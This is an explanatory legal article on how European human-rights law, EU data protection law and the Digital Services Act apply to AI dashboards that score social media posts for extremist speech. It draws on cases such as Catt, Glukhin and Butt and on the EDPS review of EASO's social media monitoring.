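# Monitoring extremist speech with AI dashboards under European human-rights law and the Digital Services Act

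## What a monitoring dashboard does and which rules apply to it

A monitoring dashboard is a tool that collects social media posts, scores them automatically and displays counts, trends or individual alerts. Newsrooms, researchers and public bodies use such tools for purposes that include spotting disease outbreaks and tracking what political podcasters say. A dashboard aimed at extremist speech processes the political statements of large numbers of people, most of whom have broken no law, so several bodies of law are relevant to its use in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, protects private life and free expression. EU data protection law applies to almost anyone who processes information about identifiable people. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the online platforms where the posts appear.

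The DSA requires platforms to disclose information about themselves, but its transparency duties do not apply to the operator of a monitoring dashboard. The operator can at most benefit from what the platforms disclose. Any duty it has to be open with the people it monitors comes mainly from data protection law and, if it is a public body, from human-rights law as well.

### The path of one post

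Both the press and the state already use monitoring dashboards. The New York Times has a "Manosphere Report", which uses large language models to transcribe and summarise new episodes of dozens of podcasts and is emailed to reporters (Andrew Deck, Nieman Lab, quoted in Willison 2026). The report gave the newspaper one of its first signals that conservative media was turning against the administration. The newsroom treats such output as a lead, and journalists go back to the original material before using anything from a language model in a story (WAN-IFRA, *Divining data*, 2025).

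The best-documented European case is the monitoring of social media for signs of outbreaks by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency. ECDC searched Twitter with a tool called Epitweetr until April 2023, when the platform put its data behind a paywall. Its successor, Episomer, collects public posts from Bluesky, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU disease-tracking tool scans social media to identify outbreaks*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions and agencies use personal data, examined Epitweetr in an opinion (EDPS, 2023). *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* (Espinosa, 2026) contains working instructions for Episomer.

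Suppose a dashboard scores one million public posts about a national election each week for incitement to violence. A newsroom might run it to report on how much incitement there is and to find stories, or a national regulator might run it, with staff who can act on individual posts. A voter writes, under their own name, that after the count "we should all pay the electoral office a visit". This could be a call to protest or a threat.

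The dashboard first collects posts by sending a query with election keywords to the platform's API, the channel through which software requests data. The API returns the voter's post along with details about the voter. Epitweetr received the author's name, screen name, location, profile description and follower count with each tweet. It received the same details for any user whom the tweet replied to, retweeted or quoted, so collecting the voter's post may also add another person's data to the database.

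The classifier, a machine-learning model, then gives the post a score for the category "incitement to violence". If the score is 0.83 and the operator has set a threshold of 0.8, the dashboard flags the post. The score measures how closely the post resembles examples that people labelled as incitement when they built the model, not what the voter meant.

The ECDC's tools select posts by keyword and use machine learning to guess the place a post refers to and, in Episomer, to sort alerts. They don't label posts for what the people who wrote them may have done. The election dashboard attaches something close to a criminal accusation to a named person's words, so the law will probably require at least as much here as it did of the ECDC.

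After scoring, Episomer aggregates posts by topic, day and place, with locations no more precise than its maps need. It uses the totals to draw trend lines, bar charts of frequent words and hashtags, and country maps. It sends an alert when a day's count is higher than expected from the preceding days; Epitweetr used a moving window of seven days by default. The election dashboard could also send alerts about the number of posts, or it could alert a member of staff to the voter's post in particular, and much of the legal analysis depends on which it does.

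Under Espinosa's procedure, staff then check each anomaly against official sources, and no Episomer data goes directly into anything the ECDC publishes. The ECDC keeps raw posts for about three months and aggregated data for about six, in an environment that only the duty officer and the epidemic intelligence team can access. It expects to collect roughly 150,000 posts a month, while the election dashboard would collect nearly thirty times as many.

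Four terms describe how well the scoring works. *Prevalence* is the true share of posts in the category, here election posts that incite violence. *Recall* is the share of those inciting posts that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of all other posts that it wrongly flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged posts that do incite violence. A low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. When incitement is rare, a classifier that wrongly flags only a small fraction of innocent posts can still produce a list made up mostly of innocent posts. Lowering the threshold catches more incitement but also flags more harmless speech. A newsroom publishing a trend line has to worry about errors in both directions, while the voter on the regulator's list mostly has reason to care about precision.

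### Who has to obey what

The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the regulator must justify its dashboard's effects on the voter's rights. The newsroom is a private body and cannot be a defendant in the European Court of Human Rights. It also has rights under the Convention, since Article 10 protects companies as well as individuals.

The Convention still protects the voter against the newsroom, but indirectly. States have what the Court calls positive obligations, which require them to secure respect for private life even between private parties. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Jurisprudence of the European Court* (Barański and Mirosławski, 2025) traces these obligations through cases on workplace monitoring such as *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, where a private employer monitored an employee and the state was held responsible for failing to protect him. By the same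 logic, the voter would first sue the newsroom in the national courts, and would bring a case against the state in Strasbourg only if those courts had failed to weigh the interests properly.

Data protection law applies much more broadly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the newsroom and, for its ordinary supervisory work, the regulator. A separate regulation with largely parallel rules covers EU bodies such as the ECDC. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a public post easily qualifies. The EDPS pointed out that anyone can paste a quotation into a search engine and find its author. It found that the ECDC was processing personal data even though the ECDC was looking for outbreaks and had no interest in individuals. A dashboard that shows only a trend line also involves processing personal data, because names are gathered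 at the collection stage.

The duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The ECDC was a controller separate from Twitter because it chose its own keywords and used the data for its own ends. A controller needs a legal basis for the processing, such as a task in the public interest. It needs a further ground to process *special-category data*, which includes data revealing political opinions or religion and will be common in posts about an election. One such ground covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This applies to what voters write about their own views on an account they knowingly chose to make public, but not to what they write about a neighbour. The controller still needs a legal basis when it relies on this ground. The EDPS treated the reuse of a public tweet as a new processing operation, subject to all the ordinary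 rules, and thought it debatable whether users would expect such reuse.

The EDPS found that the regulation did not apply when ECDC staff read selected accounts by eye and filed nothing. A reporter scrolling through election posts is doing something similar. If the same reporter uses the dashboard, data protection law applies because the processing is automated, although journalism has exemptions from parts of that law.

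Finally, the DSA applies to online intermediaries. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes its two tiers: general rules for platforms of any size, which national authorities enforce, and stricter rules for very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates once they reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month (45 million users). The Commission also enforces the stricter rules and can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Designated companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections. They must also submit to audits and give researchers access to data. A Digital Services Coordinator supervises the Act in each member state. If the regulator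 in the example holds that post, the DSA gives it powers over platforms, but whether any of those powers extends to scoring citizens' posts is a separate question.

### The questions a Strasbourg court asks

Articles 8 and 10 of the Convention matter most. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 10 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas, including ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The second paragraph of each article permits limits on the right, and the Court assesses those limits in much the same order under both articles.

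The first question under Article 10 is whether there was an interference, meaning an act that limits the right to freedom of expression and so has to be justified. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025) lists a wide range of interferences, from criminal convictions down to a media regulator's caution to a newspaper over "extremist material". One recent entry, *Selishcheva and Others v. Russia* (2025), comes close to monitoring. The authorities had refused to register candidates for municipal elections because police information showed they had taken part in opposition activities that domestic courts had labelled extremist, such as expressing political views on social media.

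Cases that involve no sanction are harder to decide. A *chilling effect*, where people say less than they lawfully could because they fear being watched or punished, can amount to an interference, and the Court has found one where an unclear law created a real risk of investigation. But it has also held that applicants must show the specific situation in which the chilling effect occurred. A voter who never learned that the dashboard existed might struggle to do so under Article 10. Article 8 may offer an easier route because it can cover records of what people do in public, as it did in *Catt v. the United Kingdom*, a case about police files on a peaceful protester.

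If there was an interference, the Court asks whether it was lawful. The measure must have a basis in national law, and that law must be accessible, precise enough for people to foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree, and equipped with safeguards against arbitrary use. The Court applies these requirements more strictly in the context of elections. In *Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary* (2020), the authorities had fined a satirical party for an app on which voters could anonymously share photographs of their ballots, under a rule that electoral rights must be used in line with their purpose. The Court found that the application of that rule was unforeseeable and that the fine violated Article 10. A measure without a proper legal basis fails at this stage, and the Court need not consider how useful it was.

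Whether an interference has a legitimate aim rarely decides a case. Both articles contain a closed list of aims that includes public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of the rights of others, and a regulator looking for incitement to violence would almost certainly be pursuing at least one of them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) notes that the Court is "quite succinct" on the subject.

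Most cases depend on whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights held that "necessary" is a stronger word than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The state must demonstrate a pressing social need and give relevant and sufficient reasons, and the measure must be proportionate to its aim. Where personal data is at stake, the Court's guide to data protection breaks the inquiry down further into whether the authorities kept collection to a minimum, kept the data accurate, deleted it in time, used it only for its original purpose and were open about how they processed it.

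### The Charter, and how the two courts differ

The EU's own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A regulator acting under the DSA or the GDPR will usually have to satisfy both the Charter and the Convention. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, the law must provide for any limitation of a right, and the limitation must respect the *essence* of the right, a core that no limitation may touch. The limitation must also be proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and genuinely serves an objective of general interest or the rights of others. The Convention has no express clause on essence, but *Limits on Limitations* points out that the idea appears in the Strasbourg case law.

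Lawyers usually break proportionality into three tests, applied in order. Suitability requires that the measure can achieve its aim. Necessity, which has a narrower meaning here than in the Convention's phrase, requires that no less intrusive measure would achieve that aim. In practice, people often treat these two tests together as the necessity of the measure. Balancing means weighing the benefit against the harm to rights. A regulator could fail any of these tests. Its classifier might be too inaccurate to measure incitement, or it might have collected a million posts when a sample of fifty thousand would have served as well. Even if the dashboard works and nothing less intrusive could replace it, the harm from frightening voters might outweigh the gain in safety.

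The three steps also appear in the Strasbourg court's case law, but Barański and Mirosławski find that the court concentrates on the balancing stage, and they quote the complaint that its decisions are too tied to individual cases to yield a tidy theory. The EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, has put more weight on necessity in personal data cases, requiring that an interference go no further than strictly necessary. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive on retaining communications data partly because the directive covered everyone, without requiring any link between the people concerned and serious crime. Collecting a million posts in a week invites the same objection. The regulator's failure to use a smaller sample could be enough to lose its case in Luxembourg, whereas the Strasbourg court would more likely treat it as one consideration in the overall balance.

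The European Court of Human Rights also gives states a *margin of appreciation*, meaning that it accepts a national authority's judgement within limits, because it is an international court supervising 46 legal systems. The margin is wider where European states have reached no consensus and narrower where political speech is at stake, a point for which Tubić (2026), in *Freedom of Expression*, cites *Lingens v. Austria*. According to Pajuste (2025), in *The Development of New Media Doctrines on Freedom of Expression*, the Court gives authorities more latitude when remarks incite violence against a person or a section of the population, and a state with a recent totalitarian past may get more room to defend its democracy. Another consideration on the state's side is the Court's acceptance that online disinformation can seriously threaten democracy, recorded in its *Defending media pluralism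 and the democratic process in challenging times* (2026).

The regulator would have a fair claim to the wider margin when it acts on a post that a person has read and found to be a call to violence. Its claim seems much weaker for the earlier collection and scoring, even though the dashboard is looking for incitement. The wider margin applies to remarks that incite violence, but the dashboard has to collect and score everything else to find them. Nearly all of the million posts are ordinary argument about an election, the kind of speech for which the margin is narrowest.

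## When reading public posts interferes with rights

A systematic or permanent record of public material may affect private life, the European Court of Human Rights said in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001). The Court contrasted such records with simple observation. Any passer-by can see a person walking down the street, and a security guard watching the same street on a screen is doing something similar. Operators of monitoring tools often answer privacy complaints by pointing out that the posts are public. This is a good answer about reading, since anyone with an account can read the voter's remark about visiting the electoral office, but it does not address record-making, which is most of what a dashboard does.

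The rule about records is older than social media. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Court held that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. It applied the same rule in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006) to a register kept by the Swedish Security Police, and held that Article 8 covered even the parts that were already public. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the police had put a man's name into a database that automatically gathered details of his train and air journeys. The Court found an interference even though anyone on the same train could have seen him and no officer had to follow him.

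### The police records on John Catt

The European Court of Human Rights considered a peaceful protester's case in much more detail in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). John Catt, a peace campaigner from Brighton born in 1925, had been going to demonstrations since 1948. From 2005 he joined protests organised by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close a local factory making weapons components. Some of those protests involved serious disorder. The police arrested Mr Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but no court ever convicted him.

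In March 2010 he asked the police what information they held about him. They disclosed 66 entries from their "Extremism database", covering March 2005 to October 2009. He had no file of his own there, but appeared incidentally in records about other people and in reports on events. The entries usually gave his name, date of birth and address and noted that he was present, and occasionally described his appearance. Thirteen had nothing to do with the factory. They placed him, for instance, at the Trades Union Congress conference in 2006, a demonstration at the Labour Party conference in 2007 and a pro-Gaza demonstration in 2009. He asked the police to delete the entries, and they refused without giving reasons.

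In Britain, the High Court held that storing data about Mr Catt did not interfere with his private life. The Court of Appeal held that it did, and that the police had failed to justify the interference. The court found it striking that the officer responsible for the database never said the information on Mr Catt had helped. In March 2015 the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal's ruling by four votes to one. All five judges accepted that storing the data was an interference and disagreed only about whether it was justified.

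Lord Sumption's opinion for the Supreme Court majority would work quite well as a defence of a monitoring dashboard. He called the intrusion minor. The police had used no intrusive methods, and they had recorded what people did openly, in public places, to draw attention to a cause. Nobody outside the police could use the entries, and being mentioned in one carried no stigma. The records could help the police judge risks to public order, find suspects and witnesses, and study how violent protest groups organised themselves. He also argued that the police cannot know in advance which intelligence will matter, because the value of any one piece becomes clear only when a pattern appears. Lord Toulson, dissenting, could not see the value of keeping a record of Mr Catt's attendance for years after the police themselves had concluded that he was not known to have acted violently.

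In January 2019 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because the police had kept their entries on Mr Catt. It nevertheless accepted much of Lord Sumption's reasoning. It agreed that the police have to collect intelligence before they can judge its value, and that they had an obvious reason to monitor Smash EDO. Nobody suspected Mr Catt of violence, but the court considered it justified to collect data on him because he had repeatedly and publicly sided with a violent protest group.

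Under their rules, the police had to keep a record for at least six years and then review it, but they had no deadline for deleting it. The Court was not persuaded that anyone had carried out these reviews in a meaningful way. Mr Catt's right to ask for deletion had also been of little use to him. The police had not disclosed everything they held on him. A clear-out in 2012 had apparently left two reports that mentioned him, but the government reported finding four more after the Supreme Court's ruling. The government argued that searching the database and deleting every reference to him would be too burdensome. The Court replied that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a reason for not removing information from it.

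The entries also counted against the police because they revealed Mr Catt's political opinions. The British courts had given little weight to the extra protection that such data gets, which was one of the Court's reasons for not simply deferring to them. The police described domestic extremism as criminal direct action "outside the democratic process", yet they had kept records of Mr Catt at union and party events, which are part of that process. Two of the seven judges, Pauliine Koskelo and Gilberto Felici, would have gone further and decided the case on the vagueness of the law behind the database. They also wrote that it made no decisive difference that the police had gathered the data at public events.

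The ruling on collection gives a regulator only limited reassurance, because it concerned police data about people who attended the protests of one group with a known record of disorder. The election dashboard collects posts from anyone who uses a keyword, and the voter has not aligned themselves with anybody. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, warned the Court that treating records of public activity as a minor intrusion would open the way to large-scale monitoring of social media. The Court did not address that point directly, but it did say that courts should look closely at unclear state powers when the technology keeps getting more sophisticated.

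### From a Telegram channel to an arrest

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) began with police monitoring of social media. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. A police report the next day recorded that "monitoring of the internet" by the underground's anti-extremism unit had found a photograph of the protest. Officers took screenshots of a public Telegram channel, then printed and stored them. The pictures did not identify Mr Glukhin, but in less than two days the police had his name and home address. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest and, according to him, said that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him about €283 for failing to notify the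 authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

Mr Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, since the government neither denied it outright nor offered another explanation for how quickly he was identified. The Court called these measures "particularly intrusive" and required a high level of justification for them, and the highest level for live facial recognition. Mr Glukhin's offence was minor and peaceful, and the data revealed a political opinion, so the Court found no pressing social need to use the technology either to identify him or to locate him.

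It is less clear how the Court would have ruled on the screenshots alone, because it treated the processing of his data in the proceedings as a single interference and based its finding of a violation on facial recognition. But when it set out the general law, it cited the older cases *Rotaru* and *Catt* for a broad rule that the authorities interfere with private life when they collect and store data on particular individuals, even if the data concerns only what those people did in public.

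In this case, routine monitoring found a political image, and a second tool identified a person from it. The operator of an election dashboard that stores posts and pictures from pseudonymous accounts could identify people the same way by adding such a tool. The newsroom may not want to do this, but somebody who later obtains its database might.

### The argument from a public speaker's expectations

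Six weeks after the judgment in *Catt*, the English Court of Appeal declined to apply it to monitoring much like the regulator's. The case, *R (Butt) -v- SSHD* (2019), concerned the Extremism Analysis Unit, a research team in the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The unit, which has no police powers, studies extremist people and networks using public and private sources, and flags university events of concern. Dr Salman Butt edits Islam21C, a website about Islamic belief, and used to speak at universities. In September 2015 the government named him in a press release as an extremist "hate speaker" and credited the unit's research.

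The unit had dealt with information about Dr Butt three times. In February 2015, when officials wanted a rough count of campus events with extremist speakers, it used digests from Student Rights, a think-tank project. The digests listed two events where he had spoken. Later that year, the unit used more Student Rights material for a report on London universities, but the report did not name him. After his member of parliament asked what evidence the press release was based on, the unit searched Facebook, Twitter, Google and his website.

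The Court of Appeal held that none of this engaged Article 8, because two conditions were not met. The person must have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information and, if it is publicly available, the authority must also have collected and stored it systematically. Dr Butt failed on the first condition because he had published his views to win people over and wanted to keep doing so. The judges noted that he was claiming privacy for the same opinions that he accused the government of stopping him from spreading. He failed on the second because the unit held little information about him, and it did not amount to a systematic record on him as an individual. The judges also rejected the suggestion that the unit had watched him covertly, reasoning that it would be absurd to call every internet search covert merely because its subject does not know about it.

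They still had to deal with *Catt*, in which the Strasbourg court had said that merely storing information is an interference. They read that sentence narrowly for two main reasons. The British government had conceded the point in *Catt*, so nobody had argued it. The earlier judgments cited there also referred only to data "relating to the private life" of a person, or to public information that the authorities had systematically collected, not to all information.

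These are fair criticisms of a loosely worded sentence, and they also apply to *Glukhin*, since Russia did not contest the interference there either. The first of the two conditions is harder to defend. In *P.G. and J.H.*, and again in *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg court called a person's reasonable expectations a significant but "not necessarily conclusive" factor, whereas the English judges made them decisive. Their reasoning also depends heavily on who Dr Butt was. It would fit a candidate or a party's press officer, who posts to reach as many people as possible. A voter who complains about the count to forty followers probably expects a few strangers to read the post, but is unlikely to expect an official to score it for incitement and file the result.

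The second condition fits Dr Butt's case better than a dashboard. Three rounds of research over a year produced very little about him, whereas software that stores a million posts every week is systematic by design. Mr Catt's case weakens an operator's possible reply that the software is systematic about the election and not about any one voter. His situation was roughly the same, since his name appeared in records about other people and other things.

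Later events also cast doubt on how the English judges assessed the harm. The judges, who did not have the libel claim before them, said that any interference with Dr Butt's privacy was of the "most modest and marginal nature". The government later settled the libel claim. According to Daily Sabah's *Muslim falsely accused of extremism receives apology from UK govt*, the government's lawyer told a court that the allegation was "wholly false", and the Home Office agreed to remove his name from the press release and pay him compensation. Bindmans, Dr Butt's law firm, says he learned during the proceedings that his name had been included through an oversight. The public accusation rested on a thin file and stood for years, so the size of a record is a poor guide to the damage it can do.

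Dr Butt took the privacy claim to Strasbourg in July 2020, and the European Court of Human Rights formally put the case to the British government that October. The Court's *Butt v. the United Kingdom* (2020) asks whether there had been an interference with his private life and, if so, whether it was justified. It describes a complaint about the unit's assessment of him as an extremist as well as the gathering of his data, so a classifier's score would fall within the same kind of complaint. Privacy International's *Salman Butt v the United Kingdom* describes the group's intervention in March 2021, in which it argued that authorities go beyond what people expect when they process social media posts for security or policing. The group added that most public bodies that openly monitor social media appear to have no procedure for auditing the practice, and so cannot tell whether it is proportionate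 or even effective.

How the application ended is unclear. In *Glukhin*, in July 2023, the Court listed its cases on records of public activity and did not include *Butt*. A government could therefore still cite the English ruling to argue that light monitoring of prominent speakers falls outside Article 8. Relying on it to justify a tool that collects ordinary voters' posts would be risky, especially in a country bound by the Strasbourg court but not by the English courts.

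### Whether monitoring alone can breach Article 10

Dashboards for extremist speech deal in opinions, so one might expect freedom of expression to be the natural ground for challenging them. The recent cases give that idea little support. Mr Catt complained only under Article 8. Mr Glukhin won under Article 10 too, but the interference there consisted of taking him to a police station, arresting him and convicting him. The Court did not rely on the monitoring of Telegram. Dr Butt's Article 10 claim was aimed at government guidance that told universities when to refuse a speaker. The judges' press summary, the Court of Appeal's *Butt (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2019), explains that it failed because he could not show that anyone had applied the guidance to prevent him from speaking. (He did win on another point. The judges quashed part of the guidance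 because the minister who issued it had not paid enough regard to a statutory duty to protect free speech in universities.)

In *Segerstedt-Wiberg* (2006), the Court went further and held that a state that stores data about people's political opinions and activities without a justification under Article 8 automatically violates Article 10 and Article 11, which protects assembly and association. The applicants did not need specific evidence that the register had hindered them. Monitoring can therefore breach Article 10 without an arrest or a fine, but this breach follows from the Article 8 breach and requires the same stored record about the same person. A voter who cannot establish an interference with private life is unlikely to have much more success with a free-expression claim.

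Judges have mostly assumed that monitoring has a chilling effect without measuring it. In *Catt* the Court wrote that keeping the data "must have had" such an effect, but cited no evidence. Mr Catt seems to have kept attending events, since police records from 2011, the year after he learned of the database, still noted his attendance. In *Glukhin* the Court said only that facial recognition "could" deter protesters. Of the courts discussed here, only the High Court in Dr Butt's case considered the evidence. According to the Court of Appeal, it found nothing convincing to show that the guidance had a general chilling effect. Dr Butt said he had received fewer invitations to speak, but he blamed the press release and the guidance, and a public accusation is likely to affect people quite differently from monitoring they never hear about.

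The best-known empirical studies of chilling effects date from 2016 and followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found an abrupt drop after that date. Because the study compared views before and after the disclosures, other changes in the news may explain part of the drop. It also measured what people read, which need not match what they are willing to post. *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) reported an experiment in which some participants saw a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Those who knew of the monitoring and thought it justified were less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular. However, participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually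 do. Neither study involved a dashboard or a European election.

Some evidence from Russia shows what people might have to fear. OVD-Info, a human rights media project whose report the Court quotes in *Glukhin*, counted 219 cases across 39 regions in 2018 in which police detained people after a protest had ended. It attributes the later growth of the practice to better tools for monitoring social networks and recognising faces, and believes that the practice intimidates potential protesters. This is good evidence of a threat, but it does not show how many people stayed at home.

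The evidence gives little support to either an operator who claims that monitoring deterred nobody or a critic who claims that it deterred everybody. This lack of evidence matters less under Article 8, because storing the record is itself an interference and the voter does not have to prove that anyone fell silent. Evidence of chilling matters more at the balancing stage, when a court decides whether the interference was justified.

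### How clearly each output interferes

A dashboard's outputs can be roughly ranked by what record of an identifiable person lies behind each one. That record determines whether there is an interference with rights at all. The seriousness of the interference, for which the EDPS has its own criteria, is assessed later, as part of necessity. The ranking is the same for the newsroom, but its own freedom of expression makes each output easier to defend.

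Weekly totals are the safest output if the system keeps nothing else. Suppose the regulator's software scores each post, adds one to a counter and immediately discards the post and its author's details. This is close to a security guard watching a screen, and the post's author would find it hard to show an interference under Article 8. EU law may be stricter. In guidelines quoted in *Glukhin*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the member states' data protection authorities, says that checking someone's face against a police database is an interference even if the system finds no match and deletes the face template immediately. Biometric data is more sensitive than a sentence about an election, so the argument may not apply to text, but an operator should not assume that fast deletion avoids an interference.

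Few dashboards would work that way, because staff need the posts to check whether a spike is real. Even the ECDC stores them for a while. Once the regulator does the same, leaving names off the chart makes very little difference if somebody can still search the database behind it for the voter's name and get a result. In that case, *Catt* suggests that there is an interference, though a slight one if the posts are deleted within weeks and few people can search them. On the reasoning in *Butt*, one post among millions is not a systematic record of anybody. An alert that counts have risen in a certain town interferes to about the same degree, since it adds nothing to what is stored, though it gives staff a reason to start opening individual posts.

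A stored list of flagged posts with their authors' names is a much clearer case of interference. Lord Sumption could say that Mr Catt's entries carried no stigma, because they recorded only that he had been somewhere. The voter's entry, by contrast, records that a machine scored their words 0.83 for incitement to violence. It looks like an accusation, concerns a political statement, and may well be wrong. A regulator would do better to accept that this is an interference and prepare to justify it than to argue that the post was public.

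A named profile that gathers the voter's posts and scores over several weeks is the clearest case of interference. It is the kind of file the Court had in mind in *Rotaru*, and it would meet the English judges' requirement of a systematic record on an individual. Lady Hale, who was in the Supreme Court majority that ruled against Mr Catt, wrote that she would have been inclined to decide the other way if the police had kept a record collecting everything they held about him. If the regulator also identifies the person behind a pseudonymous account, or runs the account's photographs through facial recognition, it is doing much of what the Moscow police did to Mr Glukhin.

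## The legal authority a public body needs

A public body needs a law that permits it to interfere with people's rights, whereas a newsroom may do anything the law does not forbid. A regulator that stores a list of flagged posts with their authors' names must therefore be able to cite the law that lets it do so. Most regulators could cite a provision, usually the one that sets out their general tasks, but it is less clear whether that provision is specific enough.

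### What the law has to contain

In *Rotaru*, the Romanian intelligence service held the file under a statute, but the European Court of Human Rights found this legal basis inadequate because the statute put almost no limits on the service's power. It did not define what kinds of information the service could record, what kinds of people it could watch, or in what circumstances, and it did not limit how long the service could keep a file. The Court also found the legal basis inadequate in *Shimovolos*, because the Russian police ran their database under a ministerial order that the ministry had never published, so the public could not find out why a name might be entered.

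A law authorising a dashboard should name the monitoring and its purpose, specify whose posts and which data it covers, and set time limits and rules on access and supervision. The law need not be an act of parliament, because the Strasbourg court accepts decrees and other secondary rules as law if the public can consult them. The GDPR takes a similar approach.

An operator with only a general mandate can still reasonably argue that the mandate is enough. The GDPR lets public bodies process personal data when they need it for a task that the law gives them, and under its preamble one law can cover several processing operations. If a regulator needed a new provision for every database, it could hardly keep a list of complaints. But the more intrusive the processing, the more precise the law has to be. People who complain to a regulator expect it to keep their letters, but those who have never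 dealt with it have no reason to think that its general mandate includes scoring their political statements.

Courts do not always decide a case on the ground that the law is too vague. In *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg court strongly doubted that the Russian rules on facial recognition were clear enough but decided the case on necessity, and in *Catt* it treated clarity and necessity as closely linked. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was stricter with an EU agency that monitored social media without clear authority.

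### The asylum office's social media reports

The European Asylum Support Office (EASO), an EU agency in Malta that helped member states run their asylum systems, began monitoring social media in 2017. EASO (2019) described the work as tracking "changes in sentiment" among potential asylum seekers, people who had applied, smugglers, human traffickers, document dealers and the diaspora. Staff looked at Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter, where they could see names or usernames, locations, opinions and pictures, and occasionally a person's age, gender or nationality.

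The EDPS gave its assessment in a letter from its Assistant Supervisor, *Formal consultation on EASO’s social media monitoring reports*. Wiewiórowski (2019) recorded that EASO staff searched for keywords, often slang and mostly in combination. In April 2019 EASO listed eight languages: Arabic, Pashto, Dari, Urdu, Tigrinya, Amharic, Edo and Pidgin English. In May it added Kurdish and Turkish. By mid-June it had dropped Amharic and added Russian, Hausa and French. No law determined which communities EASO monitored, and it could start monitoring another by adding a language to its list.

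In *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, Fanta reports that EASO sent out its findings weekly over three years. The recipients included authorities in 28 European countries, mainly ministries and asylum agencies, as well as EU bodies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. Four international organisations also received them: the UN's refugee and migration agencies, an intergovernmental forum on migration, and Interpol.

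EASO's main defence was that the reports contained no personal data. It said that staff read posts in a browser, translated them in their heads and cleared the browsing history every week. Yet a sample report that it gave the EDPS contained email addresses and a phone number. In any case, staff had to process personal data to write the reports, whatever they left out of the final version. (The EDPS later took a more relaxed view of similar reading by ECDC staff, perhaps because they filed nothing, whereas EASO's staff saved relevant posts on the platforms until they had finished each analysis.)

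EASO proposed seven articles as a legal basis, four from its founding regulation and three from a draft replacement. Wiewiórowski rejected them all. The most promising was Article 9(3), which required EASO to analyse data on any "sudden arrival of large numbers of third country nationals" and ensure that member states and the Commission exchanged information quickly. But permanent monitoring was not a response to a sudden arrival, and watching social media is different from exchanging information among governments. Another paragraph of Article 9 allowed EASO to gather information from member states, the UN refugee agency and other relevant organisations, but it did not mention social media.

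The broadest provision, Article 2(2), let EASO draw on "all useful resources" to support member states under pressure, but only under conditions set elsewhere in the regulation, so it could not serve as a legal basis by itself. The replacement regulation was not yet in force, and the articles EASO cited from it would not have covered the monitoring anyway. Gathering information on cross-border crimes such as smuggling and trafficking was outside the agency's mandate.

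This reading fits the legislators' choice to specify where EASO should get its information without including the general public. It may still seem narrow, because an agency that has to analyse migration will want to know what migrants are discussing, and legislators cannot foresee every source. Wiewiórowski suggested a modest remedy, which was for the new regulation to refer explicitly to publicly available sources and add safeguards. A lot would depend on the safeguards, because the reference alone would leave open whom the agency could watch and for how long, and would barely meet the standard in *Rotaru*.

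EASO also argued that social media users could reasonably expect the monitoring, given high-level political statements about abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski doubted that such statements had reached these users, most of whom appeared to come from outside the EU. He added that they were unlikely to expect monitoring without a legal basis. Many had shared information to help others travel, but EASO's reports helped governments control that travel. EASO stated in its sample reports that it had collected the information solely to analyse discussion in these communities, which did not explain why Interpol needed a copy.

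Wiewiórowski wrote in the letter that EASO was subjecting people to enhanced surveillance merely because they were, or might become, migrants or asylum seekers. Selecting them by language and keyword could also lead to false assumptions about how a whole community behaves. He called this a risk of group discrimination and noted that giving each person control over their own data would not prevent it. The same risk applies to an election dashboard that displays incitement by language. A chart that wrongly shows high levels of incitement among speakers of a minority language can harm all of them, even if the operator has deleted every name.

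Wiewiórowski was more cautious about chilling effects. He wrote that EASO had to consider a "possible" effect on people's freedom to express opinions and perhaps to assemble and associate. He cited no evidence that migrants had stopped posting. He objected that EASO had not convincingly explained why it concluded, in its risk assessment, that the operation could not make people less likely to exercise their fundamental rights.

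The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) temporarily banned the European Asylum Support Office (EASO) from monitoring social media because the monitoring had no legal basis. EASO dated the ban to 30 September 2019, but the EDPS website lists the letter, *Social media monitoring reports* (2019), under 14 November. In 2023 the EDPS found a similar gap in the mandate of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

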